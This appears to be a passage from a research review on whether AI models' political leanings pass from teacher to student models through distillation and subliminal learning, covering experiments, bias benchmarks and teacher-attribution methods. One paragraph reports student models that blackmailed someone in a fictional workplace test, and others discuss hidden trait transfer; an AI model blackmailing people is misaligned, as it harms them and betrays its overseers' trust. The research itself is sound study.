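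Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe's students learned a steering vector if the researchers had built the teacher by adding one, but not if they had given the teacher an instruction instead. The choice of vector may explain part of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by an animal's name, while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the instruction to love the animal. A student could match the vector from the instruction without matching the other. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a vector directly from an instructed teacher's numbers and failed, which the choice of vector doesn't explain.

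A third explanation is that the transfer comes from the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the standing instruction. A Qwen student trained by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instruction used in training, but in only 20% under one that identified it as ChatGPT.

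Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the peak disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With about 26,000 examples, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 examples, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

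So subliminal learning is not an artifact of LoRA, although Nief and colleagues were right that it depends heavily on the training set-up. Feng and colleagues suggest that learning to prefer one animal is a simple change to a model, and that low LoRA ranks and large datasets both favour simple changes. Developers often train on far more than 500,000 examples, so training all the weights would not necessarily prevent subliminal learning.

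### A topic without an attitude

A political stance has a subject and a side, and subliminal learning does not always pass on the side. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teacher models told to love cats with teacher models told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Both instructions also told the teacher to think about cats all the time, and the students seem to have learned mostly this preoccupation with cats.

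Students did pick up their teacher's attitude for other traits. They named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it and in 3% when their teacher hated it. Amjith and colleagues do not explain why the traits differed. If immigration followed the same pattern as cats, a student whose teacher opposed it might mention it more often without becoming more opposed to it.

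### Where two teachers choose different words

Tang and Yen's students acquired the attitude from teachers with different base models, a case the argument from shared weights does not cover. To find out what transmitted the attitude, the researchers looked for divergence tokens, the positions in a text where two teachers would write different next words. They gave the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers the same opening of an answer, recorded each one's most likely next token, and repeated this at every position. A position counted if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted the token that appeared there and the other teacher predicted a different one.

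About 2% of positions qualified as divergence tokens. Most were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. Whether a word qualified also depended on its context. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the other teacher's.

Tang and Yen then retrained two students, leaving these positions out of what they had to learn. As a check, they trained other students with the same number of randomly chosen positions left out. The table gives the gap in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students, in percentage points.

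| Student | Nothing left out | Random positions left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Leaving out divergence tokens removed 64% of the gap in Granite and 28% in Qwen, compared with leaving out random positions. The students answered new science questions about as well in every version. Much of the signal was therefore in a small part of the text that they hardly needed to learn the science.

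Leaving out divergence tokens still left a substantial gap in both students, although it had removed most of the effect in earlier work with number lists. Having another model reword the answers did not remove the effect either.

These results suggest that any language model can use much of the signal in the science answers. Some of that signal may have had a meaning, since the words on which the harm-avoiding teacher diverged included "hold" and "held", which can suggest caution. A habit of choosing cautious words would be easy to miss in a chemistry answer, but a student would not need its teacher's weights to learn it.

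### Hidden and open routes between developers

The model-specific form of subliminal learning is a poor explanation for why rival developers' models lean the same way. Their base models, like those of Alpaca and its teacher, differ in initial weights, pretraining text and usually size, and the Pythia table shows little transfer between models that differ in these ways. It is a better explanation when a developer trains a model on answers from an earlier version with the same base, or when two groups build on the same public base model and one trains on the other's outputs.

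A leaning can pass between models in more ways through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. In one such set-up, which Feng and colleagues also used, teachers that preferred Ronald Reagan or another target answered ordinary Alpaca prompts, and filters removed the answers that referred to the target. Follow-up work found that people and chat models could often still identify the preference by reading the remaining answers. The transfer between different models therefore probably relied on faint but readable traces of the preference. A liking for Reagan is also much narrower than a consistent set of conservative stances.

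None of this is necessary when the training data discuss the topic openly. If a user asks whether a city should cap rents, a teacher's answer may recommend a cap or decline to take a side. It may also make no recommendation but give three paragraphs to tenants who face eviction and one sentence to the supply of new housing. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the answer's attitude along with its content, including the hedging and emphasis, whatever base model the student started from.

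Data that openly express a leaning have also produced large changes when the two models came from different developers. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat made its answers about immigration far more neutral, whereas the political gaps that Liu and colleagues found after training on unpolitical questions averaged only a few points.

Emphasis and word choice fall between the two routes, and nobody has measured how much of a political leaning they carry on their own. They matter most when a developer tries to keep a teacher's politics out. A filter like the one OLMo 3's developers used for Chinese political values can remove openly political text, but a teacher's habit of mentioning one consideration before another could remain in thousands of answers that don't seem political.

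## Released models with and without a known teacher

An experiment can change the teacher and keep everything else fixed, but companies train the models they release on many sources. If teachers are the main reason that released models lean alike, a student should still resemble its own teacher more than it resembles models it never learned from. Researchers can measure resemblance fairly well, but finding out which model taught which is harder because companies have published few records of it.

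### How alike the models are

Aldahoul and colleagues placed 41 models on their scale of 2022 American voters, and all of them fell on the Democratic side. The three most conservative, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE, were still more liberal than the average woman in the survey.

The models agree less on individual issues. About half of their positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, mostly on subjects such as health care, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Of eight models compared in detail, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate. If these eight had closely copied one teacher, they should share its mix of positions as well as its overall political leaning, but their mixes differ.

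A test based on ordinary writing requests found much closer agreement. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined thousands of templates from real users' requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They gave the resulting prompts to eight models from late 2024: two versions of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen 2.5, two of OLMo 2, and GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each response on a five-point scale from entirely positive about the issue to entirely negative, with a separate label for refusals.

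They compared the models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models have the same mix of labels and 1 if their labels never overlap. Averaged over all the issues, even the least similar pair, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 0.02. But moderate differences can also produce scores this low. Two models would score about 0.02 on an issue if one wrote positively about it 58% of the time and negatively 42% of the time, and the other did the reverse.

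The two largest differences between models concerned Chinese politics. Qwen 2.5 72B often wrote positively about China's political system and neutrally about its internet restrictions, while the other models were more negative about both. Qwen's Chinese developer, Alibaba, may have intended this, or the model may have learned it from Chinese text.

For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American visitors to a voting website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all but three. They were more opposed to the death penalty than Democrats were. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), Democrats scored −0.04, and the largest model from each of the four families scored between −0.51 and −0.47. A common teacher could explain why the models all differ from Democrats in the same way on this issue, but so could similar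 rules about kindness, and the researchers leave the cause open.

One of these families, OLMo 2, has a known teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that its developers tuned it partly on answers from GPT-4o. The Llama models differed most from all the others, followed by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company as GPT-4o. This suggests that OLMo 2 was closer to Qwen than to GPT-4o-mini. That is only mild evidence against a strong effect of the teacher, because GPT-4o-mini is not GPT-4o, the gaps are small, and Qwen may have learned from OpenAI's models too.

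Models also share positions outside American politics. When Osman and colleagues had nine models judge politicians' posts, most tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose posts from Russia's ruling party. Almost all supported posts from the Palestinian ruling party, though at different rates. These positions are common enough in English-language writing that the models could have learned them without a teacher.

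### Grok and the original ChatGPT answers

Aldahoul and colleagues' test on questions from real users allows a more direct comparison with ChatGPT, the teacher Rozado suspected. The table gives the percentage of answers that at least two of the three judges put in each category.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
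| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4 | 66.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 76.2 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 29.6 | 23.5 |

All five rivals leaned further left than the original answers, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Copying those answers would not by itself make all five more liberal than the models that wrote them. The rivals may have learned from later OpenAI models, since GPT-4o was among the most liberal on the voter scale, or their leaning may have another source. The original answers are also several years older than most of the others, which complicates the comparison.

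xAI's Grok models were the most conservative of any developer's on average when Aldahoul and colleagues placed them among voters. In the conversations, Grok leaned conservative by 5.7 percentage points on war and the military and by 12.5 on surveillance and privacy. On criminal justice and economic systems, it was about as liberal as the most liberal models.

Roughly a third of the Grok answers that the judges called conservative came from 66 prompts about alternate histories of Nazi Germany. The judges called 59% of its answers to those prompts conservative. The users probably wanted fiction, so the label may reflect how readily Grok accepts a story's premise more than any view about policy. On ordinary political questions, Grok is probably less of an exception than it appears in the table. Its mixed leanings still show that a developer can weaken or break up the common leaning, but they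 don't show how xAI did it.

### Shared moral verdicts

Models from different developers also give similar moral verdicts, especially where people agree. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models from different developers on 100 moral scenarios, and all five gave the same verdict on 79. The other 21 included torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb, editing the genes of embryos, and harmless acts that break a taboo. Trained human raters typically disagree about such cases too.

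A model can learn without a teacher that hurting people for fun is wrong, since nearly all the text it trains on supports that view. The disputed cases are more informative, and there the models did not behave like copies of one another. They agreed somewhat more when they reasoned before answering, with an average of 6.7 of the ten possible pairs in agreement. Some of that rise would have happened without reasoning, because the researchers had selected these cases for the models' disagreement, and a second round of answers would remove any disagreement due to chance. Reasoning also broke the consensus in four of the 79 cases where the models had agreed, with a different model dissenting each time.

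*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) found the opposite effect when it gave models from several providers variants of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means sacrificing one. When asked to reason, the models often gave more decisive verdicts and disagreed more with each other. The two studies used different models and dilemmas, and one prompted the models to reason while the other switched on a built-in reasoning mode. Whether reasoning increases or reduces agreement between models seems to depend on such details.

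Verdicts that models share with each other but not with people are better evidence of a common source. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases, while the leading models matched one another in 91%. With two possible verdicts per case, two models that each matched the majority 88.6% of the time would agree with each other in 0.886² + 0.114², or 80%, of cases if their departures from it were unrelated. For them to agree in 91%, about six in ten of one model's departures must be on cases where the other also departs.

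When two models depart from human verdicts in the same way, this may suggest that one learned from the other, but they could also share some other source. Some of the human verdicts may also be unusual ones that any careful reader would reject, so two models could both reject them without either having learned from the other.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* reports that most models give more weight than American adults do to the moral foundations that liberals emphasize, and less to those that conservatives emphasize. The gap grew with newer and larger models from every major provider. The paper suggests that this is partly because dilemmas about loyalty often pit it against honesty, which developers deliberately train models to show. That explanation does not require a teacher model. But the paper relies on small samples of questions and answers.

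### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

Transfer is much easier to detect when the teacher has a stance that few other models share than when it leans left, as many models do. DeepSeek-R1 has such an unusual stance on Chinese politics, and its developer released six smaller models trained on its outputs.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on which R1 either refused to answer or gave the Chinese government's line in stock phrases. About 90% came from posts on Reddit and Twitter, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. The researchers removed prompts that any of three American models treated as harmful, so that general safety rules would not explain R1's behaviour. R1 gave the official line on 97% of the remaining prompts and refused on 3%. In both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before answering.

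DeepSeek made the six students by training four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 examples. The students refused or gave the official line on 15 to 30 of the same 10,030 prompts (0.15% to 0.30%). Most of these cases concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

The four Qwen students scored between 0.26% and 0.30%, close to the smaller Llama student at 0.25%. The larger Llama student had the lowest rate, 0.15%. A high rate among the Qwen students would not have been clear evidence of R1's influence, because it could have come from Alibaba's training before DeepSeek distilled them.

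R1 reached 100% on these prompts only because the researchers had kept the ones it censored. But R1 also censored more than 90% of the answers in 86 of 96 topics on a set of 2,880 new questions, so this selection doesn't explain the contrast with its students.

A more serious limitation is that the test counts only refusals and stock phrases. A student that reasoned at length and then gave a mildly favourable account of Chinese policy would pass as uncensored. The test could miss a slant like the one in Qwen 2.5 72B's positive writing about China's political system. The researchers also tested the students only in English. R1 censored 99.6% of the prompts in Chinese but 61% in Farsi, so the students' behaviour might also depend on the language.

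The students probably saw few examples of R1's answers on China. To test the effect of including more, Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples and added up to 30 of R1's answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the student refused or gave the official line on 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it did so on 82%, or 98.5% when the researchers replaced R1's answers with a single fixed refusal. The student's scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so a developer that checked only those scores would not notice the change in its answers about Taiwan.

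Censorship also increased on other sensitive topics, though less than on Taiwan. A small amount of text on a subject can therefore determine how a student model handles it, while hundreds of thousands of other examples from the same teacher may barely change the student's stance. The effect might be weaker in a student model from a non-Chinese developer, but the researchers did not test this.

### A finance model taught by DeepSeek

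In July 2026 the firm CTGT published a similar result for a much newer pair of models. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (writing as cgorlla), describes using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

The firm wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one Chinese subject and one comparable subject from elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine in China, and the Holodomor, a famine in Soviet Ukraine. This separates reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss atrocities in general. Four chat models from American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with human scores for a sample of 96. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and other subjects differed by 45 points. Distillation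 changed this difference by no more than one point in any student.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the firm sells distilled models, and Gorlla says that financial companies have hesitated to use anything derived from Chinese models. He has also been in touch with US officials while the government debates how to handle Chinese models. CTGT says that the models it ships to customers do not use Chinese ones, and it has published its prompts, scoring rules and code so that others can check the work.

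Semafor's headline goes further than the experiment, which tested whether GPT-OSS would pick up DeepSeek's stance from finance problems. GPT-OSS did not have that stance to begin with, so there was no censorship to undo. A reader who quoted the firm's report counted only 220 training prompts, none of them about sensitive Chinese subjects. Gorlla expected no transfer because the two models start from different weights. The result is reassuring for a company that wants a narrow finance tool, but it is much less informative about a general chat model that learns from tens of thousands of a teacher's conversations.

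### A student that did pick up the official line

Arthur Conmy used a setup closer to general chat training and got a very different result. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, he had Qwen 3.5 9B answer 20,000 prompts sampled from OLMo 3's tuning data, then trained Llama 3.2 3B, an American base model, on the answers. He asked the student 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, and used a Gemini model to judge what share of the documented facts the student actively denied.

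The Qwen teacher denied about 44% of them. The Llama model denied about 1% before training and about 35% afterwards. Conmy had removed every answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China, but that was only four in 20,000.

The rise from 1% may overstate the teacher's influence, because a base model may wander off the subject without denying anything, and a small model that learns to answer confidently will sometimes deny true things whoever teaches it. In a cleaner comparison, Conmy added 660 questions about China to the same 20,000 prompts. Qwen answered the original prompts in both cases, and either Qwen or Google's Gemma answered the added questions. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen answered the added questions and about 5% when Gemma did, so a few hundred honest answers on the subject outweighed whatever Qwen's other 20,000 answers had passed on.

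Conmy's result conflicts less with the one from R1's students than it seems to. He counted false denials, and R1's students could have made these too, because a search for refusals and stock phrases could have missed them. His prompts also included general conversations, and he reports follow-up work suggesting that other political content in them may be a cause. If that is right, the student learned its stance on China from answers about other political topics, and a filter for Chinese subjects was too narrow to prevent this.

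He also found that the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B already had much of this stance, which is why he used Llama. A student built on Qwen could therefore strongly resemble a Chinese teacher for reasons unrelated to distillation.

Transfer was just as uneven when Google DeepMind varied the teachers of a commercial model. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo 3's prompts, with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, or from the models that had taught OLMo 3. They measured how often each student blackmailed someone in a fictional workplace scenario and how often it doubted that the year was 2026. Both rates roughly followed the teacher's, although the students blackmailed more often than their teachers and doubted the date less often. The choice of teacher hardly affected a third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly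 that an answer was wrong.

None of these traits is political, but the experiment shows that a student can take on some of its teacher's dispositions and not others from the same set of answers. A resemblance on one issue is therefore weak evidence of a resemblance on another.

### Recognizing a teacher by its sentences

When a company doesn't disclose a model's teacher, outsiders can look for traces of it in the model's writing. Jang and colleagues developed a method for this, called SCOUT, that needs only ordinary answers. To ignore what an answer is about, SCOUT replaces every word with its part of speech, so "the old bridge collapsed" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. It then counts each run of three to five labels. Averaging the counts over many prompts gives each candidate teacher a profile. SCOUT drops the 15% of patterns that distinguish the candidates least, then measures how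 far the student's answers are from each profile.

Some candidates write in a style close to everyone's, so a short distance alone is not enough to identify the teacher. SCOUT takes the student's distance from a candidate's profile, subtracts the other candidates' average distance from that profile, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those other distances. In an invented example, a student is 0.30 from R1's profile, and the other candidates average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The student's score for R1 is (0.30 − 0.40)/0.05 = −2. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher, but if the two lowest scores are too close, the method can return no answer.

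The researchers tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two of R1's Qwen students. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts. It also correctly found that the original Qwen models were not students of R1. An earlier method based on similar patterns identified nine of the 12 on mathematics prompts and only one on conversation prompts.

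Those two Qwen students are among the six that Naseh and colleagues tested. Both still wrote with R1's sentence patterns, but they refused or gave the official line on fewer than 0.3% of the prompts about China. A student can evidently keep its teacher's sentence patterns without keeping a political stance that appears in the teacher's answers almost without exception. If a model writes like ChatGPT, that would therefore be good evidence that it learned from ChatGPT's text, but weak evidence that its politics came from ChatGPT.

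SCOUT would be more useful as a first step: researchers could sort released models by their likely teachers, then test whether models with the same teacher also have similar leanings. But SCOUT can identify only teachers on its list of candidates, and Jang and colleagues warn that it may not distinguish successive versions of one model or models that have learned from each other. Failing to find a teacher also doesn't prove that there was none. If ChatGPT taught many of the candidates, its influence would be especially hard to isolate.

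### Accusations and missing records

Since 2025, laboratories have become more open about their suspicions of rivals than about their own data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported attempts to collect their models' answers for training competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading laboratories' joint body, took up the issue in February 2026. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation and defines distillation as copying a model's "knowledge and capabilities", with no mention of values.

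The alleged copying is large enough to matter. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting 16 million exchanges, about 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train R1's six students. But the accusers compete with the accused, and the total doesn't show how many exchanges the laboratories trained on or how many touched on politics.

DeepSeek is one of the accused laboratories. In the table of real conversations, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by only 0.2 percentage points in their share of neutral answers and by one point in their share of liberal answers. This similarity does not establish copying, because two models can have the same shares but take sides on different questions, and the original ChatGPT answers were almost as neutral. DeepSeek's stance on Chinese politics cannot plausibly have come from an American teacher, so even if the accusation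 is true, its developers changed or replaced whatever the borrowed answers would have taught it on that subject.

A proper comparison would also need models known to have had no teacher, which are hard to find among recent releases. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes the pretraining data of GPT-OSS only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The model's knowledge cutoff is June 2024, so the text could include ChatGPT's answers unless OpenAI filtered them out.

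This gap in the record can hide a teacher's influence. If every model in the comparison has learned from ChatGPT, a model known to have done so will look no closer to ChatGPT than the others, even if ChatGPT shaped the leanings of them all.
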